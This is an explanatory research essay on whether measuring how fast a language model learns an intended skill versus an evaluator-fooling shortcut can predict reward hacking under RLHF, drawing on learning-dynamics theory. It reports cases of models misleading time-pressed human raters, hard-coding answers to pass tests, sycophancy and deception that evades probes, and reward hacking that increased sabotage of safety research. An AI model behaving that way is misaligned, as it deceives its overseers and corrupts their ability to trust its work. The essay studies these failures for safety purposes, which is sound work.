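# Can relative learnability predict whether feedback training produces the intended skill or a shortcut that fools the evaluator?

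## What are the intended skill and the shortcut, and why might one be easier to learn?

Developers train large language models partly through feedback. The model writes an answer, a person or program scores it, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score stands in for something the developers care about, such as whether the answer is true or the code works. Reward hacking happens when a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

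*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested human readers who scored a model's answers to questions about a long story. For each question, the model had to pick one of two possible answers and argue for it. The story was about 5,000 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the reader had three minutes to score the answer, which is too little time to read the story properly. The model could raise its score by getting better at finding the right answer, or by getting better at persuading the reader to accept whichever answer it picked.

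Finding the right answer is the intended skill here, meaning the ability the developers want training to produce. The hurried reader is the evaluator, which can be anything that scores outputs in training: a person, a learned model of people's preferences, another language model acting as judge, or an automatic test. Arguing well for any answer is an evaluator-fooling shortcut, a behaviour that earns a high score without the intended skill. A shortcut doesn't have to involve an intention to deceive. Steinhardt (2023), in *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization*, also leaves intent out of the definition of deception, so even a habit of opening with "There is no single right answer" when there clearly is one counts as deception.

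Learnability is how quickly a behaviour improves under a given training process, model and data. Relative learnability compares that speed for the intended skill and the shortcut.

### How the training works

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with up to billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training needs a loss, a single number that measures how bad the model's outputs are. Gradient descent calculates whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, then adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower it. A training run repeats this step many times.

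In pretraining, the loss measures how little probability the model gave to the token that came next in a huge body of text. A pretrained model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, which continues "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush and then runs on into the governor of Florida, an executive order and facts about the calendar. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the same loss but changes the text to examples of good answers, so the model learns to answer.

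In reinforcement learning, the model has no text to copy. The model, called the policy, produces a rollout, which is one sampled attempt at a task. The evaluator returns a number, the reward, and the update makes high-reward rollouts more likely and low-reward ones less likely. Asking people to score every rollout would cost too much, so in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second language model, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that developers can refine the reward model with more human feedback as the policy changes.

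Wen and colleagues distinguish three scores. The first is correctness, which careful experts could establish without a time limit. The second is the rating a person gives under time pressure. The third is the automatic score that training uses in place of that person, and it inherits the person's weaknesses.

For mathematics and programming, developers often replace the reward model with an automatic check, such as a set of tests that a program must pass. A persuasive argument can't change a test's result, but the test checks only a small part of what matters. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained models on coding problems, some with visible example tests. One model-written program for a grid-colouring problem returned a hard-coded number for each of three grid sizes and zero for every other grid.

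Most RLHF recipes also penalise the policy for moving away from the model it started as. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the standard objective, which in words is to maximise

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models give every response the same probability and grows as the trained model favours responses to which the starting model gave low probability. The number β sets how strongly training penalises this divergence. Developers accept the penalty because the reward is, in Lambert's words, "at best a proxy objective", and optimising a policy too far for it will produce behaviour that people did not want.

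### Reward, initial propensity and learnability

Training can produce a shortcut instead of the intended skill because the shortcut earns more reward, because the model already used it often before this training began (its initial propensity), or because training improves it faster. Discussions of reward hacking often don't distinguish these causes.

In the story task, whether reward favors accuracy or persuasion can depend on the reader, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the model is right 60% of the time, and the reader approves 70% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Overall approval is then 58%. Raising accuracy by ten points would lift it to 61%, while persuading the reader to approve ten points more of the wrong answers would lift it to 62%. Suppose instead that a more careful reader approves 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Overall approval is still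 58%, but the same gain in accuracy would now lift it to 66%, and the same gain in persuasion only to 62%.

If a model is capable enough to maximise its training reward, the reward alone determines whether it learns the intended skill or the shortcut. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that such a model will give the evaluator's answer when the evaluator makes learnable mistakes, meaning that the model's best guess about what the evaluator will accept differs from its best guess about the truth. The theorem covers only the result of successful training, not how long training takes or whether a real run gets there.

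The objective with the KL penalty leads somewhere similar, with initial propensity added. For any two responses to the same prompt, its exact optimum satisfies

final odds = starting odds × exp(reward difference ÷ β)

Suppose β is 0.1 and a response with a starting probability of 1% earns one more unit of reward than its alternative, which starts at 99%. The response's odds increase by a factor of about 22,000, and its probability rises to over 99%. If the rewards are equal, the odds don't change.

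Learnability doesn't appear in that formula, but it still matters, partly because real training runs stop before they reach the optimum. The formula also wrongly assumes that training can set the probability of each response freely for each prompt. To favour the right answer on a story it has never seen, the model needs an ability that carries over from the stories it trained on, but a confident tone carries over without any understanding of the story. The basic reason to suspect that shortcuts are often easier to learn is that one habit works for every question, while the right answer differs each time. As part of a hypothesis, Wang and colleagues make the related claim that producing surface features that score well is easier than improving the underlying reasoning. That claim needs to be tested by measurement in each case.

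Initial propensity matters in a real run because reinforcement learning can only reinforce behavior that appears in a rollout. If a trick appears once in a thousand attempts, a batch of 16 rollouts for one prompt has a 1.6% chance of containing it, and a batch of 64 has about a 6% chance. But a higher starting rate doesn't always make the trick take over sooner. In Deng and colleagues' coding runs, a model that hacked more often at the start could take substantially longer to reach the point where hacking dominated. Their scoring also gave the same reward to an honest solution and a successful exploit, so a difference in reward between those two cannot explain the outcome. On a hard problem, though, most of the other attempts fail, and the exploit scores well above them.

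Learnability is the hardest of the three to measure, because a behaviour that receives more reward or appears more often will also improve faster. So if the shortcut wins, that alone doesn't show it was easier to learn. A fairer test would be to train each behaviour separately, from the same starting model and with equally strong feedback, and count the updates each one needs to reach a stated level of performance. Those counts might still not hold when the two behaviours compete in the same run.

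The shortcut isn't always easier to learn. Steinhardt points out that pretraining text contains a lot about truth and politeness and some flattery, but comparatively little about how to deceive a particular person, such as which sources that person is likely to check. With little feedback data, a model should therefore lean towards truth or mild forms of deception. Blatant deception also has to succeed often before it earns more reward than honesty. In Steinhardt's example, a supervisor rates answers from 1 to 7, giving 6 to a good honest answer, 6.5 to a deceptive answer that goes unnoticed, and 1 to a deceptive answer that is caught. If deception succeeds with probability p, its average rating is 6.5p + (1 − p), which exceeds 6 only when p is above about 91%. A model that succeeds half the time loses reward by trying, so ordinary training discourages the practice it would need to improve.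 Steinhardt also concludes that such deception could appear suddenly once a model crosses the threshold, although differences in success rates between inputs would smooth the jump.

### From surface bias to deliberate deception

Shortcuts also differ in how much a model has to work out about its evaluator. The simplest ones exploit a surface bias in the evaluator. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how models from GPT-5.1 onwards increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. While training a "Nerdy" personality, OpenAI had unknowingly given high rewards to creature metaphors. A model can pick up a habit like this without any information about the person reading.

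Sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear at the cost of accuracy, requires more of the model than long-windedness does. The model has to infer what the user believes and adjust the answer to fit. Wang and colleagues place the two on the same level because both exploit superficial features that correlate with high scores. That grouping suits a catalogue of evaluator flaws, but for learnability it matters that only sycophancy depends on the user.

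Deliberate deception also requires the model to choose an output because it will create a false belief that benefits the model. Outputs alone often can't show whether this is happening. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) discusses a model that gets past a monitor by summarising applicants from a disfavoured background in more critical language. The model might be planning to conceal its bias, or it might have a trained reflex to describe certain nationalities more harshly. Telling these apart takes experiments that vary the cues to see when the behaviour changes. An invented quotation in the story task could likewise be deliberate deception or a trained reflex.

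Evidence about one of these grades may not apply to the next. Wen and colleagues tested a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately fine-tuned to write flawed programs when a trigger appeared, but it did no better than chance on the misleading answers that ordinary feedback training produced. Even similar-looking forms of deception can occur at different rates in the same model. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports that Gemini-2.5-Flash deceived readily when instructed to but much less when it only had an incentive, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro stayed highly deceptive without any instruction.

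However, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites an Anthropic study in which learning to reward hack drastically increased deception and sabotage of safety research. Training one kind of misbehaviour can therefore increase another, but this doesn't show that measuring how fast a model learns to flatter would predict how fast it learns to lie.

### A forecast that could fail

The hypothesis under test is that we can predict whether the intended skill or a named shortcut will dominate, and when, by measuring both before a training run. Deng and colleagues define the onset of reward hacking as the first training step at which at least half the rollouts hack, and a forecast could use that as its threshold for dominance. The forecast would have to give a range of steps with probabilities, since repeated runs of the same recipe reach onset at different times.

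The hypothesis fails if such forecasts do no better than guesses. Even if they do better, relative learnability adds nothing if forecasts based only on reward and initial propensity are just as accurate. The hypothesis is also limited to named shortcuts, because someone has to think of a shortcut before anyone can measure it. Nobody at OpenAI was looking for goblins, for example, so this kind of forecast would not have covered them.

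In its *Learning Theory* agenda, the UK AI Security Institute treats forecasts of this kind as unsolved. It asks whether researchers could predict when a model is likely to develop scheming tendencies, so that they could intervene before the harm and expense. It proposes training two reward models on separate sets of features to see whether a sudden divergence between their gradients predicts upcoming reward hacking. It also proposes defining a "deceptive-goal indicator", a measurable statistic that would track whether a model is concealing an objective of its own, and testing whether simple scaling laws can predict when the indicator spikes. The institute lists this indicator among questions on which it knows of no prior work.

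UK AISI says that most current explanations of why language models fail on inputs unlike their training data "amount to post-hoc stories", such as that the model relied on a brittle shortcut, whereas a quantitative theory could have predicted the failure in advance. Reward hacking is a different problem, but an explanation that calls a shortcut "easier to learn" only after the model has learned it is also post hoc.

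## Why do neural networks learn some functions before others?

Predicting which behaviour will improve faster requires knowing what determines the speed of learning. Researchers can calculate that speed exactly for a few simplified networks. None of these networks is a language model, so the value of each result depends on how well its assumptions hold for one.

### Strong correlations come first

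Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, calculated how fast a deep linear network learns. Such a network multiplies its input by one matrix of parameters after another, with no nonlinear step in between. Multiplying the matrices together gives a single matrix, so the extra layers don't let the network represent any function that one layer couldn't, but they change how it learns.

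The network learns the correlation between inputs and outputs in the training data. The singular value decomposition, a standard operation in linear algebra, splits this correlation into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern in the inputs with a pattern in the outputs and has a strength, s. If the inputs are species and the outputs are their properties, the strongest mode might separate animals from plants, and a weaker one might separate birds from fish.

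In a network with two matrices, and in suitable coordinates, each mode passes through one number p in the first matrix and one number q in the second. The network's grasp of the mode is the product a = pq, and learning is complete when a equals s. Gradient descent changes p in proportion to q(s − a) and changes q in proportion to p(s − a). If p and q start out equal, the product follows

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

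where τ is one divided by the learning rate. Because a appears on the right-hand side, a mode that starts near zero hardly moves for a long time, then rises quickly and levels off at s. Its time to half strength is

(τ/2s) × ln(s/a₀ − 1)

where a₀ is the starting value. With a₀ = 0.001, a mode of strength 4 gets halfway in about 1.04τ, and a mode of strength 1 takes about 3.45τ. When the strong mode is halfway, the weak one has reached less than 1% of its final value. Anyone testing the network at that moment would conclude that it had learned the strong pattern and knew nothing of the weak one, although the weak one was already growing exponentially.

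The starting value also affects when a mode is learned. The weak mode would have to start at about 0.11, more than a hundred times higher, to reach half strength at the same time as the strong one. The starting value is roughly analogous to initial propensity, so we can't tell from learning order alone which behaviour will come first in a model that already has some of one behaviour.

Saxe and colleagues checked the formula against simulations with 32 input patterns, each linked to 1,000 properties that followed a tree-like hierarchy. The formula matched linear networks with small random starting weights reasonably well. A nonlinear network behaved similarly on the same task, though they warned that the similarity was "likely to be problem dependent".

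The proof assumes linear layers, inputs rescaled to be uncorrelated, and small starting values arranged so that the modes don't interfere. A pretrained language model meets none of these conditions. It is nonlinear, the words in a text are heavily correlated, and feedback training starts from parameters that are already large and structured. The same stage-like learning occurs more widely, but *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists formal results only for linear networks and for two-layer nonlinear networks on specific data. Proving it for the whole of training in deeper networks remains an open problem.

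### The kernel account

Researchers can also solve the case of extremely wide networks. As the width goes to infinity, each parameter moves so little that the network's response to training stays fixed throughout. The neural tangent kernel describes that response by measuring, for any two inputs, how much an update that changes the output on one will also change the output on the other.

The kernel has eigenfunctions, which are patterns of outputs across the inputs that training can correct independently of each other. Each eigenfunction has an eigenvalue λ. With squared error as the loss and a learning rate η, the remaining error follows

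error along eigenfunction i at time t = starting error × exp(−ηλᵢt)

At ηt = 1, an eigenfunction with λ = 4 has about 2% of its error left, while one with λ = 1 has about 37% left. The strongest are again learned first, but without the long plateau that precedes each mode's rise in the deep linear network. Every error starts falling immediately, and its decay rate never changes. An early measurement would therefore be enough to forecast the rest of the run, if the kernel really did stay fixed.

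*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) uses this account to explain why networks learn shortcuts from unbalanced data. In the Waterbirds image dataset, for example, 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of water and 95% of the landbirds in front of land. A network should learn to recognise the bird, but it can classify most of the training images correctly from the background alone.

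They modelled such data as a set of clusters and trained a linear network on it. If the cluster centres are at right angles to each other, the eigenvalue for cluster k is

λₖ = v + πₖmₖ²

where πₖ is the cluster's share of the data, mₖ is the length of the vector to its centre, and v is the average variance within clusters. Suppose one cluster holds 95% of the data and another 5%, both centres have length 1, and v is 0.1. The eigenvalues are then 1.05 and 0.15, so the network learns the direction of the large cluster seven times faster. Nothing in this example makes the large cluster's pattern simpler. The network learns it faster because it is more common.

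A fast start wouldn't matter much if the slower feature always caught up. Lim and colleagues therefore also calculated the weight that each feature has in the fully trained network, which is

πₖmₖ / (v + πₖmₖ²)

In the same example, the large cluster's feature ends with a weight of about 0.90 and the small one's with about 0.33. If v is only 0.001, the weights are 1.00 and 0.98, and the imbalance almost disappears. So in this model the shortcut keeps its influence because examples within each cluster vary. This second result doesn't require an infinitely wide network, because it describes the best linear solution however training reaches it. It also weakens an earlier explanation, that shortcuts arise because standard classification training tends to push examples as far as possible from the decision boundary. A strong penalty on large outputs removes that tendency, but the boundary in the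 calculation still tilts towards the common feature.

### Measuring availability

To test the idea on practical networks, Lim and colleagues defined a measure of availability. It takes a labelling of the training examples, written as a list g of +1s and −1s, and the kernel matrix K for those examples, and computes

availability = gᵀKg / (‖g‖² × ‖K‖)

The value is high when the labelling aligns with the eigenfunctions that have the largest eigenvalues, which the network should learn fastest.

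After pretraining on the large ImageNet collection and further training on Waterbirds, the standard image classifier ResNet-18 correctly identified 93% of waterbirds on water but only 47% of those on land. It also mistook 24% of landbirds on water for waterbirds. A "shortcut label" that counted a bird as a waterbird only if it was also on water had higher availability than the true label. The same was true on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which the task is to detect blond hair and most of the blond people are women.

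This is limited evidence for forecasting, partly because Lim and colleagues chose the shortcut labels after training, based on the networks' predictions on test images. They were therefore using the measure to explain a known outcome. The Waterbirds label also combines the bird with the background, so it isn't a pure shortcut. The network's test predictions matched it about 83% of the time and the true label about 82%. The gap in availability was also small. After 1,000 updates with the usual classification loss, it averaged 0.015 over five runs, with a spread of 0.045. With squared error, the gap was clearer, averaging 0.018 with a spread of 0.008.

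In some of their other experiments, the measure did respond to things a forecaster could know beforehand. In a set of handwritten digits where a small patch in the corner predicted most of the labels, enlarging the patch from one pixel to seven pixels across raised its availability. But availability also rose when the patch matched the true label more often. The measure therefore doesn't fully separate how easily a network can use a feature from the feature's predictivity, meaning how reliably it indicates the right label. Other researchers have varied predictivity independently.

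Pretraining reversed the order in one experiment. The task was to tell dogs from cats when 95% of the cats and only 5% of the dogs were dark. Without pretraining, colour had higher availability than species, and the network learned to depend on colour. After pretraining on ImageNet, which contains many dogs and cats, species had higher availability throughout training, and the network depended more on species. The training data for the task, including the colour shortcut, were the same in both cases.

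The measure failed in another experiment, in which Lim and colleagues shrank the birds in Waterbirds by 40% and trained a network from scratch. The background label had lower availability than the true label, yet the network's predictions ended up closer to the background label. Most of the training images showed landbirds, so the network first learned to answer "landbird" every time, which kept the measure from detecting the background shortcut the network learned next. A model in feedback training may have many possible shortcuts, so the same problem could easily arise there.

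Language models don't meet the assumptions of the kernel account, because they have finite width and their kernels change during pretraining. Feedback training might change the parameters little enough for a fixed kernel to be a fair approximation, but someone would have to check this for each run.

### Smooth functions before rapidly changing ones

The kernel account does not identify which functions have large eigenvalues. For many networks, they include smooth functions. Any function can be written as a sum of waves, and high-frequency waves change quickly as the input changes. Networks tend to fit the low frequencies first, which is called spectral bias.

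In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a six-layer network to reproduce a sum of ten waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network learned the low-frequency waves first, even when the highest-frequency wave had ten times the amplitude of the lowest. They also randomly changed the parameters of trained networks, which damaged the high frequencies much more than the low ones. This suggests that high-frequency functions need many precisely coordinated parameters, which take longer to reach by gradient descent.

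*The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) reports that the time a wide, shallow network takes to learn a frequency k grows as k², so ten times the frequency takes about a hundred times as long. This result is for data spread over a sphere, and it may not hold after small changes to the network's design. For example, a two-layer network without bias terms (constants added at each layer) can't learn odd frequencies, including some very low, simple ones.

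Learning smooth functions first often helps a network learn the intended skill. When Rahaman and colleagues added high-frequency noise to the targets in a digit-recognition task, the network fitted the true function by about the 200th iteration and only later began to fit the noise. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) confirmed that modern image classifiers also have a spectral bias, although its effect depends on the low frequencies that dominate natural images.

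Frequency is harder to define for text, because words don't lie along a line. The nearest equivalent is how often a small edit to the input changes the correct output. Changing one character can break a working program, and adding "not" can make a true claim false, but neither edit much affects how confident or polished the text seems. By this analogy, correctness is a higher-frequency target than tone and should take longer to learn. This is still a conjecture for language models, because the proofs assume continuous inputs with a known distribution.

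### Simple statistics before complex ones

Another line of research describes learning order by the properties of the data that a network uses. The simplest property of a set of images is the average value of each pixel, followed by the correlations between pairs of pixels and then by relations among three or more. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, proposed that networks use these statistics in order. (SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is gradient descent on small random batches of data.)

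This order of learning can be derived for a single artificial neuron that separates two classes with a straight line. The line's direction first follows the difference between the class averages, then turns to account for how the inputs vary together, and finally adjusts to higher-order statistics. The function never becomes more complicated, because it stays a straight line throughout, but the information that determines its direction does.

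They had no such derivation for deeper networks, so they ran an experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They built imitation training sets that reproduced its statistics with increasing accuracy, trained identical networks on each, and tested them all on real images. For about the first 50 steps, a ResNet-18 trained on an imitation that matched only the averages and pairwise correlations of the real photographs did as well as one trained on the photographs themselves. Networks trained on images from a better generator did as well for about 1,000 steps, and those trained on images from the best one for about 2,000. So during the first 50 steps, the network trained on real photographs gained nothing from statistics more complex than pairwise correlations.

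A ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet learned faster but in the same order. This is relevant to feedback training, which also starts from a pretrained network. But the result comes from a single image classifier, and the dogs-and-cats experiment shows that pretraining can reverse the order in which two particular features are learned.

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) provide direct evidence from language models in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*. They proved that, for text, the equivalent of these statistics is the frequency of each token, pair of tokens or longer sequence. They then generated artificial text that had the same single-token frequencies as real text but was otherwise random, and did the same for pairs. They measured how well models from the Pythia family, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, predicted this text at different points in pretraining.

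The models reached their best early score on the single-token text before they did on the pair text, both between about 64 and 256 steps into training. Performance then worsened until about step 1,000, as the models began to predict structure that the artificial text lacked. It later improved again, apparently because the models had learned to pick up a passage's statistics while processing it. Training with other random seeds changed these curves very little.

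This ordering has the best support in language models of any described here, but it covers a stage that models pass within the first few hundred steps of pretraining, long before any feedback. Rewards may not produce the same order. If they do, a reward that depends on a few words should take effect sooner than one that depends on how a whole argument fits together. The goblin metaphors used by OpenAI's models would fit that pattern, since a few creature words were enough to raise the score, but nobody has shown that this is why the habit spread.

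The cause of the ordering is also uncertain. *Position* (2026), an argument for studying models during training as well as afterwards, points out that networks may learn common patterns first, and that many common patterns in natural data might also happen to be simple. The cluster calculation by Lim and colleagues shows that frequency alone is enough to produce an order. Whether frequency or simplicity determines the order matters for forecasting. If frequency does, developers could slow the learning of even a very simple shortcut by making it useful in fewer training examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, notes that the strongest evidence would come from deliberately changing the training data, which researchers seldom do at realistic scale because of the cost.

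### Functions that networks learn in steps

Some functions are hard to learn because learning only part of them doesn't improve predictions. Suppose each input is a list of +1s and −1s, and the target is the product of three of them, x₁x₂x₃. Given only one or two of these values, the product is still equally likely to be +1 or −1. A network that uses only two of the three relevant values therefore predicts no better than chance. If the list has 100 values, the relevant three are one of 161,700 possible groups.

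Now suppose the target is x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. The input x₁ by itself correlates with the target, so the network can learn it first. The network then needs to add only x₂ to get the second term, and only x₃ to get the third. This makes the full function far easier to learn than x₁x₂x₃ alone, even though it looks more complicated.

Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, proved that networks can learn functions with such chains in polynomial time, which grows as a fixed power of the problem's size. The proof covers inputs made of +1s and −1s and a special procedure that trains the network one layer at a time. In experiments, more standard networks with ordinary training also learned staircase functions. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) describes how later work extended the idea with leap complexity, the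 largest number of new inputs a network has to combine at once if it takes the terms in the best order. The staircase has a leap of one and the bare product a leap of three.

Networks can learn such products without a staircase, but slowly. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes earlier work in which the number of steps grew roughly as the number of inputs raised to a power proportional to the size of the product. Success came suddenly, after a gradual internal change that didn't show up in the loss. Forecasts from early progress can therefore mislead, since a flat loss curve can mean either that the network isn't learning something or that it will soon succeed.

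In feedback training, partial credit plays the role of the staircase. Rewarding a program for each test it passes provides intermediate steps, whereas rewarding it only for passing every test resembles the bare product. Shortcuts can also differ in whether partial progress is rewarded. Each additional confident phrase may slightly raise a hurried reader's rating, but in Steinhardt's example a half-competent deception lowers the rating.

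The theorems don't apply directly to a language model, whose inputs aren't independent +1s and −1s. More importantly, the size of a leap depends on what the network can already compute. If pretraining has given the model a feature equal to x₁x₂x₃, the hard product becomes a single step. A pretrained model has a vast number of such features, so no one can determine the remaining leaps from a description of the task.

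### A race between pathways

Networks also learn faster when one component serves many tasks. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) studies gated networks, in which switches turn parts of an otherwise linear network on or off for each input. In its main example, a network has to pass information from any of M sources to any of M destinations. It could use a separate pathway for each of the M² routes, or one shared hidden layer for all of them.

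Every route that uses a shared layer contributes to its training. If P routes run through a hidden layer, the factor that sets its growth rate is proportional to P, and the factor for the layers on either side is proportional to √P. Ten sources and ten destinations make 100 routes, so sharing everything makes the hidden layer's factor 100 times larger than with separate pathways, and the factor for the layers on either side ten times larger. When a network contains both shared and separate pathways, both learn by reducing the same error. The shared pathways grow faster, and once they have removed the error, the separate ones stop learning.

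In their simulations, the shared solution dominated reliably only when training covered at least about 40% of the routes. It then also worked on routes the network had never trained on. Versions of the task built from digits and photographs had a similar threshold. The starting parameters also had to be small. With large ones, the network fitted the training routes just as well, but it did so in the way the kernel account describes, without forming a shared solution, and it failed on new routes.

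On this account, which behaviour a network learns first depends on how many training examples reward each one. Shortcuts may be easier to learn because one habit works for every question, so nearly every update strengthens it. But the same mechanism can favour the intended skill, and in these experiments the solution learned fastest was the one that generalised correctly. If a varied set of tasks all reward careful checking, then checking becomes the shared component, and fewer updates strengthen a trick that works on only one kind of test.

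The mathematics assumes that the switches are set in advance for every input. A language model has to learn its own routing, and after pretraining it already has many kinds of shared components. So how strong each pathway is at the start matters as well as how fast it learns, just as the starting value a₀ mattered in the deep linear network.

### Simple for which network?

These results do not give a single ranking of functions from simple to complex in which to look up the intended skill and the shortcut. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) observes that researchers use "several inequivalent notions of simplicity". For example, the product of three inputs has a shorter formula than the staircase but is harder for a network to learn. Even under one definition of simplicity, the order changes with the architecture, the data and the pretraining.

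Even before training, networks with random parameters favour functions of a particular complexity. Teney and colleagues found this bias and traced it to components such as the activation function, the nonlinear step between layers, as summarised in *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (Lai and Jin, 2025). Another paper, *Sometimes less is more*, reports that one group has changed the bias by designing activation functions that make networks favour complex functions over simple ones.

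Ordinary design choices, such as how a model's input is divided, also affect what it learns. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (Yu, Maddix and colleagues, 2025) compared pretrained forecasting models that read a series of numbers in patches. A model that read one value at a time captured the fast variations in a signal much better than one that read 16 at a time, which largely missed them. Language models also read text in chunks (tokens), so a similar choice could affect which textual patterns they learn easily.

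Training data can determine which of two rules a model learns, even when the architecture is fixed. To turn "The dog that is barking can swim" into a question, a speaker moves "can", the main verb's auxiliary. A cruder rule would move the first auxiliary, "is". *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) reports that characteristics of the training data determine which rule a language model's simplicity bias favours, so neither rule is simpler for every language model.

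The amount of training data also affects which function a network learns. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as describing the training data in as few bits as possible, counting both the bits needed to state a rule and the bits needed to correct its errors. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to state and leaves 0.3 bits of error per example, while the intended rule takes 1,000 bits and leaves 0.1. The shortcut gives the shorter description for fewer than 4,500 examples, and the intended rule does for more. In the paper's tests on partly synthetic data, networks moved from simple shortcuts to complex features in the order this calculation predicts. The intended rule gives the shorter description on large datasets only because it predicts the labels better. If an evaluator reliably rewards the shortcut, the intended rule loses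 that advantage, and more feedback should not move the model away from the shortcut.

Pretraining is the hardest of these influences to account for, because it changes how hard every later rule is to learn. Colour was the easier way to tell dogs from cats for the ResNet-18 trained from scratch, while species was easier for the pretrained one. A language model that has read millions of programs and arguments may need only a few updates to learn a difficult skill or an elaborate way of misleading a reader. A forecaster therefore has to measure the learning order on the model that will enter feedback training, using that run's tasks and evaluator, rather than infer it from a general theory or a different model.

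## When a shortcut and the intended feature both fit the data, which does a network use?

A network can learn one feature first and still end up relying on another, so learning order alone doesn't show which feature it will use. To find out, researchers have built datasets in which a shortcut and an intended feature both predict the label. They train a network on the data, then separate the two features and see which one its answers follow. Each example comes with a label, so no evaluator scores the outputs. This setup is simpler than feedback training, but it lets researchers control how well each feature predicts the label and how hard it is to learn.

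*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions, and groups many earlier failures under that definition. One example is a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others.

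They also give a toy example in which the training images always show stars in the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. A network could tell them apart by shape, by counting white pixels (the moons are smaller) or by location. A simple network learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved. Test images with the same layout could not have revealed this, because all three rules classify them correctly. The architecture mattered too. A convolutional network could not have used location, because it processes every part of an image in the same way.

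Unlike these shortcuts, one that fools an evaluator keeps earning reward for as long as the evaluator stays the same. The pneumonia network failed as soon as it was tested at a new hospital.

### One simple feature against many complex ones

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defined a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify the examples using that feature alone. The simplest feature needed one piece, because a single threshold separated the positive examples from the negative ones. A more complex feature, in which the two classes alternated across five bands, needed four.

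Their standard synthetic dataset had one simple feature and 49 complex, five-band features, any one of which was enough to predict every label. To see which features a trained network used, they shuffled some of them between examples, which broke the link with the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the network to guessing, while shuffling all 49 complex features made essentially no difference. Networks also relied on the digit rather than the vehicle when trained on images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, with a zero always paired with a car and a one with a truck.

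The networks relied on the simple feature even when it was less predictive than the complex ones. Shah and colleagues made it uninformative for 10% of the examples, so a classifier that used only this feature could reach at most 95% accuracy. The networks still used it exclusively, although any one of the complex features would have given 100%.

These networks could learn the complex features. Shah and colleagues chose five and seven bands because gradient descent learns such features quickly in practice. The outcome depended on how the features compared with each other, so measuring how hard the intended skill is to learn on its own would not have predicted it.

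The result is extreme partly because Shah and colleagues built the data from cleanly separate features, and a single one was enough to solve the task. They only conjecture that the same happens on ordinary datasets, and their proof covers a network with one hidden layer and a simplified dataset. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later gave a general definition of a simple feature and established the bias more thoroughly, but also only for networks with one hidden layer.

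### Varying predictivity and availability separately

Shah and colleagues compared features of fixed types. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) built a data generator that separately adjusts a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) and its availability (how easily a network can extract and use it).

The generator picks a label, +1 or −1, then draws one number for the intended (or "core") feature and one for the shortcut. Both come from bell curves centred above zero for one label and below zero for the other. Each number's sign therefore predicts the label, and moving the centres further apart makes the prediction more reliable. The centres lie 1.28 standard deviations from zero for 90% predictivity and 1.04 for 85%.

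The generator builds the network's input from these two numbers by multiplying each one by its own random direction in a 100-dimensional space and adding the results. To make a feature more available, the generator can multiply it by a larger factor before adding it in, which is called amplification. It can also make a feature less available by nesting, or passing it through random nonlinear layers that the network has to undo.

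Even an ideal classifier uses the shortcut to some extent if both features carry information about the label, so Hermann and colleagues compared each network with the statistically optimal classifier for its data. When the core feature has a predictivity of 90%, the shortcut has 85%, and their correlation within each class is 0.6, as in the study, the optimal classifier gives the core feature about 2.5 times the weight of the shortcut. Amplification doesn't change the features' relative influence on this classifier, because it can cancel a larger factor with a smaller weight.

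They defined shortcut bias as

bias = network's reliance on the shortcut − optimal classifier's reliance on the shortcut

Reliance compares how closely a classifier's decisions follow the shortcut alone with how closely they follow the core feature alone. The measurement used 900 inputs covering a grid of combinations of the two features, including many in which they disagreed. The bias runs from −1 to 1, and zero means the network uses the shortcut exactly as much as it should.

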